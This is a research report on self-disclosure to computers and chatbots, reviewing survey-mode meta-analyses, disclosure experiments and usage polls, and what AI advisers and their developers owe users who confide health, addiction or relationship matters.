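# Self-disclosure to machines and the duties of an AI adviser

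## Confiding in an AI adviser: the question and its terms

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information about oneself. Psychologists measure it by how much a person tells, how intimate the content is, or how willing the person is to tell it. Since the late 1960s researchers have compared what people tell a computer with what they tell a human interviewer, at first using computerised questionnaires and later using programs that hold a conversation. The comparison matters more in practice now that general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are widely used, because people bring them intimate matters, meaning subjects that people normally share only with someone they trust, such as health, sex, relationships, addiction, debt or suicidal thoughts. An AI adviser is an assistant or specialised chatbot that gives a person advice about their own life. This report asks whether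 people really tell such an adviser more than they would tell a human, and why, and what the adviser and the company behind it then owe them morally and legally.

Suppose a person tells a general assistant that they drink every day and that their partner does not know, and asks how to stop. People have reported similar disclosures. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University in the United States, asked people what they tell an AI but would not tell other people, one answered "My addiction issues". Another mentioned trying to quit smoking, and a third had looked up medications that they could not discuss with relatives.

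In one message, the person has told the assistant about a habit, a secret and a wish to change. They have also disclosed a fact about their partner, who has not agreed to any of this. They have not said how much they drink, for how long they have been drinking, what medicines they take or whether they have ever had a seizure. These details matter at least as much as what they did say, because the right advice depends on them. A heavy daily drinker who stops all at once can go into withdrawal, which in severe cases causes seizures and can kill, while someone who has a glass of wine with dinner runs little risk of that. To answer carefully, the assistant therefore has to begin by asking someone who has just confided in it to confide more.

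At least one company is involved in a conversation with a chatbot, and often two, though the person may feel that they are addressing a single listener. The two roles are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both in the case of ChatGPT, while a firm that builds a wellness app on another company's model is only the deployer. Either may store the conversation. Companies commonly train chatbots on what users write, according to KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, though some have said that they will not do so with their health products. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains in a footnote that rating an answer in Claude with a thumbs up or thumbs down shares the conversation with the developer. A partner who uses the same laptop may also read the conversation, and a court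 may order a company to produce its records.

If the person had told a doctor instead, the doctor would owe them competent care, which here includes asking about withdrawal, and confidentiality, a duty not to pass on what they said in confidence. A therapist would owe much the same. For both, confidentiality has exceptions, especially when someone's life is in danger. A lawyer, whom the person might consult before a separation, would owe confidentiality and also loyalty, so the lawyer could not use the drinking against the client or act for the partner in the same dispute. Lawyers are the standard example of a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for a person who depends on them. A friend would ordinarily owe nothing that a court would enforce, only the discretion and honesty expected of friends, and a friend who also knows the partner may find it hard to be both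 discreet and honest.

Confidentiality, which stops a listener from volunteering a secret, is easy to confuse with legal privilege, which lets a person keep certain communications, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of court. A doctor who has always kept patients' confidences may still have to testify where the law grants no privilege. US federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapists but no general one for physicians, while many states grant physicians one by statute. If the drinker and the partner later fight over custody of a child, what the judge hears can depend on whether a conversation was privileged.

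A chatbot belongs to no profession, so it does not automatically have these duties. For some users, that is part of the appeal. One respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they had discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot but hidden them from a therapist, fearing that the therapist, who has a duty to act on danger, would force them into inpatient treatment.

### How many people ask

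Estimates of how many people use AI for personal, health or emotional matters range from one in ten to more than six in ten. Much of the variation comes from whom the pollsters counted and how loosely they defined such use.

Two good American surveys found that about a third of adults use AI for health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In that survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as explaining lab results or working out what is causing a symptom. More than half of that group, 18% of all adults, used them to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. KFF surveyed 1,343 adults online and by telephone in February and March and found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental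 health in the past year. Over the same period 80% had asked a health professional, so most people who ask AI do so in addition to asking a professional. A later KFF poll, published in June, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier (KFF, 2026).

Emotional support is a rarer use. One in ten US adults ever uses a chatbot for it, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). KFF found that 9% of adults had talked through their own troubles with an AI, as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's result. KFF's broader figure for mental health, 16%, also includes people who only looked up symptoms or compared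 treatments.

The larger numbers mostly describe AI users, not the whole population. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The second figure matters more because it suggests that the people most likely to ask are also the ones a bad answer could hurt most. The American Psychological Association's *Stress in America™ 2026* (2026) draws on a poll of 3,132 US adults in July and August. An article in the Russian newspaper Век, *Почти половина пользователей ИИ обсуждают с ним личную жизнь* (2026), gives the results for AI users. It reports that 49% had at least once talked to an AI as they would to a friend, and 47% had used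 it in some way that resembled therapy. Both measures are broad, since the first includes people who did so only once and the second includes such uses as getting help to understand a therapist's recommendations. Regular or frequent therapy-like use ranged from 26% of AI users under 30 to 3% of those over 61.

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, so any share of users is about a third smaller as a share of adults. The highest figure, and the only one here from a range of countries, is in AXA's *Mental health*, a June 2026 press release about a survey in 18 countries, in which more than six in ten people turned to AI for psychological support. AXA is an insurer, not a research institute, and its result is so far above the others that the question was probably very broad. Clinicians are seeing the habit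 in their practices. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* covers a survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, of whom as many as 77% reported that their patients use AI for some purpose.

Developers can count what people type, which avoids the errors that poor memory and embarrassment cause in surveys. Anthropic drew a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. It found about 38,000, or 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Claude's users are not representative of the public, and the classifier will have misclassified some conversations. The count also excludes people who asked only for facts or general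 opinions, so a question about alcohol withdrawal would not count unless the drinker also asked what to do.

A topic can take up a small share of conversations and still involve a large share of users. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, yet one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users sends such a message in a given week, and over 40 million people do so every day.

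None of these counts separates asking from confiding. The nearest evidence on that distinction is Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). In May 2026 the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users for the Center, and 27% of the weighted sample had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. The Center calls this group "AI companion users", a generous label, because the most common of the seven purposes was amusement. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters. But 39% said they had told an AI things they would not tell other people, which comes to about one in ten of all adult internet users. Only 31% of the group strongly trusted that their conversations were private, so at least some of those who confided did so without strong trust in their privacy.

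### The argument in four steps

Arguing from such figures to the conclusion that AI companies have special duties to their users takes four steps, and each could be wrong.

It starts from a claim of fact: people disclose more to machines than to humans. The 39% cannot establish this, since the Center put the question only to people who already used AI for personal or playful ends, and since the same people may tell their friends a good deal that they never type. Experiments are better placed to settle it, because researchers can assign people at random to a machine or a human and compare what they say. They usually report the gap as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary:

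d = (average with the machine − average with the human) / standard deviation

If disclosure scores average 52 with a computer and 50 with an interviewer, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.2 means that a random person from the computer group has a 56% chance of outscoring a random person from the interviewer group, compared with 50% if the machine made no difference. At 0.8 the chance is 71%. The same average gap could arise because everyone said slightly more, or because a few people revealed something they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Only the second possibility matters for the drinker. This first step fails if the gap is close to zero, or if it exists for computer forms but not for chatbots that converse like people.

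One explanation is that people disclose more to machines partly because of what they believe about them. Survey researchers have long known of social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good. Impression management is the related practice of deliberately shaping what one reveals so as to be seen favourably. Someone who thinks that no human is listening has less reason for either. On this account, the effect depends on whether people believe a human is observing their answers, even if they are wrong. One of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's respondents had told an AI about embarrassing things from childhood but declined to repeat them in the survey because "people are going to read this". Yet convenience may explain much of what looks like candour. Among those who had asked AI about health, KFF found that 65% gave speed as a major reason and 36% gave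 feeling more comfortable looking things up privately, while 19% could not afford to see a provider. If people confide in machines mainly because machines are quick, cheap and available at any hour, their beliefs about who is listening explain little.

The next step in the argument is that disclosure makes the person more vulnerable and the adviser better informed. The drinker's message creates a record that could reach the partner or an employer, but it also lets the assistant warn about withdrawal, which it could not do for someone who had asked only how to be healthier. This step would fail if the extra information were trivial or false, or if the company kept no record and the assistant gave everyone the same answer.

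On this argument, the adviser therefore owes more: restraint in drawing people out, truth about who can see the conversation, a proper response to danger, greater care where a mistake would do more harm, and a readiness to disagree rather than show sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. An assistant cannot be sued, so any legal duty falls on the developer or the deployer. The conclusion that the adviser owes more follows only if some moral or legal principle connects a person's exposure to another party's obligation. Even then, a duty may rest on grounds unrelated to people telling machines more. A company that misstates who can read a chat wrongs the user whether they typed one guarded sentence or a confession. And the assistant should warn the drinker about withdrawal even if the same person would have told a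 doctor just as much.

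## Do people tell computer forms more than interviewers?

Early computerised questionnaires were forms with fixed questions, which respondents answered by pressing keys. Researchers compared the answers with those people gave to an interviewer or wrote on paper. These comparisons are the longest record of evidence on whether people disclose more to machines, and they include large randomised experiments. But a form does not react to the answers, so it is a poor stand-in for a chatbot.

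### A computer interview about suicide

In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and his colleagues, including David Gustafson, described a computer interview for suicidal patients that they had developed at the University of Wisconsin. The patient answered questions about risk factors, and a mathematical model used the answers to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide. The 22 patients who took the interview preferred it to talking to a physician. In a separate retrospective study, the computer predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did.

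A year later the team published a comparison with experienced clinicians in which the program was better at identifying the people who attempted suicide and slightly worse at identifying those who did not. A program that flagged more people as at risk would produce the same pattern. The numbers were also small. Time's *A computer may know*, a magazine report on the Wisconsin work, mentions a comparison of 72 cases and cites three correctly identified patients as the computer's success.

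None of this shows that patients told the computer more than they would have told a physician, because the program could have predicted better from the same disclosures. It asked everyone the same questions and combined the answers by formula, while a clinician may forget a question or misjudge a reply. Levine, Ancil and Roberts found signs of such misjudgement in *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, a study of 102 patients in hospital after deliberate self-harm. Each patient answered questions on a computer and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better, and the patient's personality influenced how the psychiatrist judged the symptoms.

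Clinicians were also easy to beat at this task. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) examined 4,800 inpatients using most of the measures that earlier work had found predictive, but failed in every attempt to identify those who would later attempt or die by suicide. The lasting but more modest result from Wisconsin is that a small group of people in serious trouble were willing to answer a computer's questions about suicide, and liked doing so.

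### Thirty-nine studies from 1969 to 1994

Two decades of experiments followed, with conflicting results. Weisband and Kiesler's meta-analysis, *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (1996), pooled the results of 39 published experiments from 1969 to 1994. These experiments compared people's answers to personal or unflattering questions on a computer with answers given on paper or face to face. On average, people disclosed more on the computer, with an effect size (d) of 0.33. This means a random person at the computer has a 59% chance of disclosing more than a random person in the other group.

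The studies behind that average disagree widely. If all 39 had measured the same effect and differed only by chance, the usual test statistic for disagreement would have been around 38, but it was 340. When Weisband and Kiesler removed the six most extreme studies, the rest agreed fairly well and the mean fell to 0.21. The six, on balance, had found much larger effects. They were removed for being extreme, without any fault having been found in them, so 0.21 describes most of the studies but is not a corrected version of 0.33.

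The size of the effect depended most clearly on what the computer replaced. The mean d was 0.62 in 15 comparisons with a face-to-face interview and 0.20 in 30 comparisons with a paper form. These correspond to a 67% and a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person using the computer would disclose more than a randomly chosen person in the other group.

The effect was also larger for sensitive measures (d = 0.35) than for others (d = 0.16). Weisband and Kiesler counted a measure as sensitive if it asked for information people do not normally discuss with casual acquaintances or colleagues, such as their mental health, drug use or criminal record. Medical and psychiatric patients showed a significantly larger effect than students or other adults. This fits the idea that people hold back more from a listener who has power over their lives, such as a doctor who can admit them to hospital. However,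 Weisband and Kiesler pointed out that the patients probably also had less money, less knowledge of computers and more experience of traditional tests than the other groups.

The effect also shrank over the years, though unevenly. It averaged 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, then fell significantly in the last group, from 1992 to 1994. Early researchers had used more sensitive questions and more patients, but the decline remained when Weisband and Kiesler looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. One possible reason is that the public had learned what computers can do with information. The evidence for this is weak, because students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults did, showed no smaller an effect (0.29, against 0.16 for other adults). Another possible reason, which casts more doubt on the early results,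 is that early programs often did not let people go back and change an answer, as they could on paper. Some of what researchers counted as disclosure may therefore have been answers that people would have changed if they could.

Even so, the effect had not disappeared by 1994, and it worried Weisband and Kiesler. If people are less guarded at a computer because they wrongly feel they are in private, they wrote, "the world has discovered an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information".

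### Computers against paper

Comparing a computer with paper is the stricter test of whether the machine itself matters, since neither requires people to speak to anyone. The best-known experiment of this kind was part of the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males in the United States. Turner, Ku and colleagues, who published the results in *Science* in 1998, randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to a paper questionnaire or to audio computer-assisted self-interviewing, in which respondents hear the questions through headphones and answer on a keyboard. The estimated rates of sex with another male, injecting drugs, and sex with someone who injected drugs were each at least three times as high in the computer group as in the paper group.

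*Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (Portner, 1998) reports that 5.5% of the young men who used the computer said they had had sex with another male, compared with 1.5% of those who used paper. For using crack cocaine in the past year, the figures were 6% and 3.3%, and for carrying a gun in the past month, 12% and 8%. The two groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour.

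The ratios are less reliable than they sound, because only a fifth of the sample, about 340 people, answered on paper, and 1.5% of that is about five people. If ten had given that answer, the computer's figure would have been less than twice as high. But the difference does come from a few people, about four in every hundred, revealing a secret on the computer that similar young men did not reveal on paper.

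The headphones also helped respondents who read poorly, which may explain part of the result. If that explained all of it, the groups should have differed on ordinary questions too. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, suggested that respondents thought other people were less likely to read an answer on a computer drive than one on a sheet of paper.

A Minnesota study found the opposite. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, Beebe and colleagues (1998) asked 368 students about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse, on computer or on paper. The students attended four centres for nontraditional and low-performing secondary pupils around Minneapolis and St Paul. Those who used paper reported more of most behaviours and experiences. Among those who used computers, the students who sat very close to others reported least, and the researchers blamed the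 lack of privacy in most school computer rooms. A neighbour can read an upright screen more easily than paper lying flat on a desk.

Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled experiments that compared computer and paper questionnaires on drug and alcohol use, sexual behaviour, delinquency and victimisation. They had 460 effect sizes from 48 samples, with more than 125,000 respondents, and included the Minnesota and *Science* studies. They call their measure an odds ratio, but define it as the share of people who report a behaviour on the computer divided by the share who report it on paper. The pooled ratio was 1.19, so if 10% of people admit to something on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer. A standard conversion gives a d of roughly 0.1, about half of what Weisband and Kiesler found for the same contrast.

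The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. For delinquency (1.14) and victimisation (1.07) it was too close to 1 to rule out chance. The computer helped more with more sensitive behaviours. Gnambs and Kaspar ranked behaviours by how often American teenagers left the question blank relative to how often they answered yes, and the gap was wider for heroin and cocaine than for smoking and drinking. By that ranking, a computer makes less difference to whether someone admits to drinking every day. Sexual abuse was an exception, because questions about it ranked among the most sensitive but the computer increased reports of it much less than the ranking predicted.

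Gnambs and Kaspar found that privacy in the room explained more of the variation between American studies than anything else they tested. Their statistical model predicted a ratio of 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people who answered in a group. The Minnesota result is an extreme case of this. Neither the presence of a survey administrator nor spoken questions made a significant difference, which suggests that the headphones did not produce the result of the *Science* experiment. The predicted ratio also no longer declined steadily over time. It fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 by 2005, and Gnambs and Kaspar thought the spread of web surveys might explain the rise.

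Their sample has two limits that matter for AI advisers. They left out both surveys that could identify the respondent and studies of patients with severe mental illness, although Weisband and Kiesler had found the largest effects in patients. The typical respondent was also only 19, and just two of the samples they could use to study age had an average age of 40 or more.

Other pooled results show little or no difference between computer and paper. Dodou and de Winter (2014) found that social desirability is the same in both, as reported in *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*. Gnambs and Kaspar's later *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* covers scales of social desirability, personality and psychopathology (symptoms of mental disorder). The average difference between computer and paper was 0.01, and leaving people unsupervised did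 not change it.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the finding that people report more drug use on a computer. A social desirability scale typically asks people whether they agree with statements such as "I have never told a lie", and measures how much they exaggerate their virtues in general. Someone may exaggerate equally on a computer and on paper, yet admit to using crack cocaine only on the computer. The result for psychopathology is harder to reconcile with greater disclosure on computers. Many of the measures that Weisband and Kiesler coded as sensitive were psychiatric tests, and on such tests people no longer seem to disclose more on a computer than on paper. On this evidence, a person filling in a depression questionnaire would report about the same symptoms on either.

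### More disclosure and more accurate disclosure

Nearly all of these studies count what people report, and researchers have usually taken the higher count to be nearer the truth. They have good reason to, because people mostly underreport stigmatised behaviour. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that face-to-face surveys of American women captured only 35% of abortions. Gnambs and Kaspar cite surveys that put smoking rates up to nine percentage points below those found by biological tests. In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Tourangeau and Yan (2007) conclude that misreporting on such topics is quite common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report.

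Still, an extra "yes" on a computer may be a typing mistake, a joke or a misunderstanding, and when a behaviour is rare, a few false answers can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 1,000 have used a certain drug and that half of them admit it. If 1% of the other 980 press the wrong key, the survey will show about 20 users, half of whom have never taken the drug. If a confusing keyboard raises the error rate to 3%, the count will nearly double without anyone becoming more candid.

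Near Mombasa in Kenya, 139 women and 259 men, many of them sex workers, answered the same questions by audio computer and face to face. According to *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, 10.8% of the men told the computer that they injected drugs, compared with 2.3% who told the interviewer. Reports of rape among men were also higher on the computer, at 8.9% compared with 3.9% face to face. Those differences look like candour, but 49.3% of the women also told the computer that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% face to face. The likeliest explanation is that many of them misread a question about paying for sex as one about being paid for it, a mistake that an interviewer would have caught.

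Some answers in Mombasa went the other way, with participants reporting sex work, anal sex and sex between men less often on the computer than to interviewers. Researchers had recruited them to an HIV trial because of these behaviours. They may have concealed the behaviours on the computer, or they may have exaggerated them to the staff who decided who could take part. The counts alone don't show which. People may also answer questions on a computer without understanding them. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a paper on a trial in Zambia, mentions Zimbabwean adolescents who admitted doing this because they were embarrassed to ask what the questions meant.

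To tell candour from error, researchers need to know the true answer. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) asked recent university graduates about their academic record, including embarrassing matters such as bad grades, and checked the replies against the university's files. They assigned the graduates at random to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. Graduates reported more sensitive information on the web than to the interviewer, and reported it more accurately. The automated telephone system came in between. Some people in each group never answered. If graduates with bad grades had dropped out of one group more than another, that group would have reported fewer bad grades even if everyone who answered told the truth. Because the researchers had records for everyone, they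 could separate this effect from lying.

This is the best evidence that the extra disclosure is largely true, but it covers a narrow case. A bad grade is a mild secret, and the graduates may have suspected that their university already knew it. The study also compared the web with a telephone interviewer, not with paper. Gnambs and Kaspar describe two checks on more serious matters. In one, people's answers about risky sex predicted their sexually transmitted infections better when they answered by audio computer than when they answered an interviewer. In the other, which used biological tests to study drug use, answers on a computer were somewhat more accurate than answers on paper. But they also cite research in which people who could not be identified reported more undesirable behaviour, but less accurately, perhaps because nobody could hold them accountable for their answers.

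An AI adviser needs accurate answers more than a survey does. False answers do little harm to a survey if they cancel out across thousands of people, but an assistant helping one person stop drinking has only that person's account to go on. If it accepts the person's first figure for their daily drinking because people are supposedly honest with machines, it may underestimate the danger of withdrawal.

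### Removing the interviewer and adding the computer

Replacing an interviewer with a computer both removes a person and introduces a machine. A paper form only removes the person, so comparing all three shows roughly how much each change affects what people disclose.

Most of the gain comes from removing the interviewer. Rogers, Miller and Turner (1998), in *Effects of interview mode on bias in survey measurements of drug use*, cite strong evidence that people report substantially more drug use on questionnaires they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar quote two figures from Tourangeau and Yan's review. Across seven studies, reports of illicit drug use typically rose by a factor of 1.3 when people filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Moving from paper to computer raised reports by a factor of only 1.08. Weisband and Kiesler's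 0.62 and 0.20 follow the same pattern. Taken at face value, they would mean that a paper questionnaire provides about two thirds of the computer's advantage over an interviewer. That fraction is rough, because only six of their 39 studies included both comparisons. The others differed in their questions, respondents and dates, any of which could have widened the gap between the two figures.

A machine can evidently lose some of its advantage by resembling an interviewer. Kreuter and colleagues' graduates disclosed less to the automated telephone system than on the web, even though no human was on the line. Hearing a voice may have made them feel somewhat as if they were being interviewed, but seeing the question may also make it easier to answer carefully. Weisband and Kiesler mention an early experiment in which people revealed less when a talking face on a screen asked the questions than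 when the same questions appeared as text.

A person who drinks every day and has told nobody may therefore disclose nearly as much on a paper form as on a computer. They are likely to disclose less to a doctor who asks about drinking in person.

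## Do people tell chatbots more than humans?

People who hold back less on a form than with an interviewer may not hold back less with a chatbot, because a chatbot, like an interviewer, asks questions, reacts to the answers and keeps the conversation going. Experiments that directly compare human and artificial conversation partners find, on average, no difference in how much people disclose.

In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each, people dealt one to one with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot, a virtual character or a robot, and the human and the agent did the same job equally well. Zhou and colleagues averaged the results separately for 23 kinds of response. Only nine of the studies measured self-disclosure, and they produced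 21 results.

For self-disclosure, the average Hedges' g (d with a small correction for small samples) was 0.025 in favour of the artificial partner. At this size, a random person talking to the agent has a 51% chance of disclosing more than a random person talking to the human. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.21, which is consistent with a small effect in either direction but not with one like the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found when computer forms replaced face-to-face interviews.

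A result this close to zero could be due to too little data, so Zhou and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict what was observed. The results were about 11 times as likely if the partner made no difference as if it made one, which by convention is strong evidence for no difference. The conclusion held when they changed their assumptions about how large an effect to expect, though no such test can distinguish a tiny effect from none.

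People disclosed about as much to artificial partners as to humans, but they had not simply forgotten what they were talking to. Across the wider set of studies, they behaved less generously towards the artificial partners (−0.65) and rated them less competent (−0.46) and less likeable (−0.35).

The review by Zhou and colleagues has two limits that matter for AI advisers. None of the generative AI studies they found in their February 2024 search met their criteria, so many of the machines in their sample followed fixed rules or had a hidden human operator. They also included only healthy adults, most of whom met their partner once, in a laboratory or online.

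The average of 0.025 also covers only the effect of the partner being artificial. To qualify, a study had to give the human and the machine the same role, task and level of performance, though their voice and appearance could differ. This matching removes most of the practical differences between a chatbot and a doctor. A chatbot is available at three in the morning, does not hurry and cannot admit anyone to hospital. The early form experiments, by contrast, removed the interviewer's face, voice and presence all at once. A person deciding whether to type a secret into an assistant or make an appointment weighs all these differences together.

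### Changing only the label

Researchers can isolate the effect of the partner's identity further by keeping the partner's words the same and changing only who people think wrote them. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues did this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), which reports two experiments with 492 students in Germany. Participants answered a series of questions in writing and read a partner's answer after each one. The exchange looked live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand. Some came from real students, and others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model used to generate six fictional students and their answers.

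In the comparison of labels, 334 participants answered personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Those who thought they were writing to an AI wrote answers about 8% shorter and felt less close to their partner than those who thought they were writing to a human. But they disclosed no less about themselves by the researchers' measure, on which both groups scored about 34.

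That measure is crude. Software measured the share of words about the self, emotions and social life, so "My family makes me happy" scores far higher than "I drink a bottle of vodka every day". The result shows that people wrote in an equally personal style under both labels, but they could still have kept their worst secrets from only one of the partners.

The partner's answers made a small difference. When all participants believed their partner was human, those who read PaLM 2's answers used slightly more self-disclosing words than those who read real students' answers (34.8 against 33.3, a barely significant difference). PaLM 2's answers contained more such words than the students' did, and participants tended to disclose more when their partner did. A chatbot that admits to being one cannot honestly encourage disclosure this way, because it has no treasured memories to share in return.

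A much smaller experiment found that the label did affect disclosure. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, each participant had a short conversation with two chatbots, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human. Participants disclosed more to the one introduced as human, and thought that they had. There were only 22 participants, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, and they may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. It is also unclear whether they believed the introduction. The paper's abstract describes a "false belief" that one partner was human, but PsyPost quotes a clarification that the effect appeared even when participants knew it was not. If so, introducing a chatbot as human can lead people to disclose more without deceiving them. Neither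 experiment suggests that people disclose more because a partner is labelled as a machine.

### Talking aloud to a person, a robot and a speaker

When people speak instead of typing, they seem to say more to a human. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three experiments at the University of Glasgow. Each participant sat in a soundproof room and answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker, in random order and from the same script. One of the researchers played the human and also operated both devices, which participants believed worked by themselves. The questions in the first experiment were about student life. The later experiments added subjects such as relationships, and the third also covered physical and mental health.

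| Average words per answer | To the human | To the robot | To the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (26 people) | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 (27 people) | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 (61 people) | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences in the first experiment could be due to chance, but those between the human and the devices in the other two are too large for that. Participants also rated their disclosures to the human highest in all three experiments, although the gap between human and robot in the second was not significant. The researchers had told participants that nobody would actively listen to their conversations with the devices, which gave them some reason to feel more private, but this did not make them talk more.

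The human may have had an advantage as a listener because people keep talking when someone nods and looks interested, and the smart speaker could do neither. In the third experiment the researchers programmed the robot to nod, but the gap between human and robot stayed at about 41 words. The questions had also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nodding.

Participants gave the human longer answers, but these were not necessarily more intimate. The share of emotional language did not differ significantly between the partners in any of the experiments, so participants apparently told the human more of the same kind of thing. A listener that cannot judge has an advantage only when people have something to hide, and many of the questions, such as those about hobbies, gave participants little to hide.

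In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 participants talked to either a human or a chatbot, which showed either little or much empathy, and then rated how intimate their own disclosures had been. The ratings did not differ between human and chatbot. With about 143 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect size (d) of 0.33 or more, but would have missed one of 0.2 more often than not.

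Participants feared judgment less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate their disclosures were. If that is right, people might tell an anonymous human helpline more than they would tell a chatbot that requires an account in their own name.

### More questions and shorter answers

Most of these experiments gave the human and the machine the same number of questions. Outside the laboratory, a machine can ask many more because it writes them faster. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) allowed this difference in *Can AI interview?*. A language model interviewed 20 university students by text chat, and two trained but non-expert humans interviewed another 21. The interviews covered times when the students had needed help with their studies, including a time when they had not asked for it. All the students used the same chat window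 and knew which kind of interviewer they had.

The human interviewers took an average of 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, and the model took three. The median interview length was almost the same for both, a little under half an hour, so the model asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14. Students wrote 65% more per interview for the model (3,244 characters against 1,968). Their individual answers to the model were shorter, at 112 characters against 150, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance.

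So whether the students told the machine more depends on whether one counts per question or per conversation. They clearly gave the machine more text per conversation, but part of the difference came from the researchers' limit of 44 questions. Seven of the 20 AI interviews reached it, and a lower limit would have produced less text. The extra text was also no more revealing. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and the interviews conducted by humans scored slightly higher (3.8 against 3.6), a difference again within the range of chance.

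The chat window also had a button for skipping a question. Five students, all talking to the model, used it 22 times in total. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may have fewer social consequences, that students may have treated the interview more like a survey, or that they may have tired of repetitive follow-ups. The first explanation would complicate the usual account that people confide in machines because they feel less pressure to look good, since they may also feel less pressure to answer.

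This matters for the person who drinks every day and asks an assistant how to stop. An assistant could ask all the questions relevant to withdrawal in a minute or two, while a doctor with a short appointment might not get through them. The person might then tell the assistant more in total without being franker about any one item. However, a general assistant mostly answers questions, while the model in this experiment was told to keep asking them.

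The model was also far weaker than the assistants people now confide in. It was a small open model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and it malfunctioned so badly on the first day that they discarded all four interviews it conducted. A better model would presumably ask better follow-up questions, which might lead to longer answers. It might also seem more like a person. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots drew more disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

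### Imagined consultations

The experiments that most clearly favour humans in medical settings involved no conversation. Frick, Brünker and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Disclosure/Concealment of Medical Information Given to Conversational Agents*, asked 148 people in Germany how fully they would discuss eight kinds of medical information, on a scale from 0 to 4. The group that imagined a physician averaged 2.66, while the group that saw a sample chat with a conversational agent averaged 2.14 (d = 0.47).

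The gap was clear for illegal drugs, sexual behaviour and the illegal use of prescription medicines, but could have been due to chance for exercise, eating habits, and alcohol and tobacco. This is nearly the reverse of what Gnambs and Kaspar found, which was that people disclosed more on computer forms than on paper, and that the difference grew with the sensitivity of the behaviour. Shame may explain their result, whereas participants here may have feared leaving a record, since a chat log that mentions illegal drugs could do more harm than one that mentions exercise. Frick and colleagues had told both groups that medical confidentiality applied, but participants may not have believed it would hold equally well for software.

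The study also found no difference in how much people would conceal, but this is weak evidence in the agent's favour. The concealment scale includes statements such as "I have an important secret that I've never revealed to anyone". Whether someone has such a secret does not depend on whom they imagine talking to, so the scale was very unlikely to show a difference.

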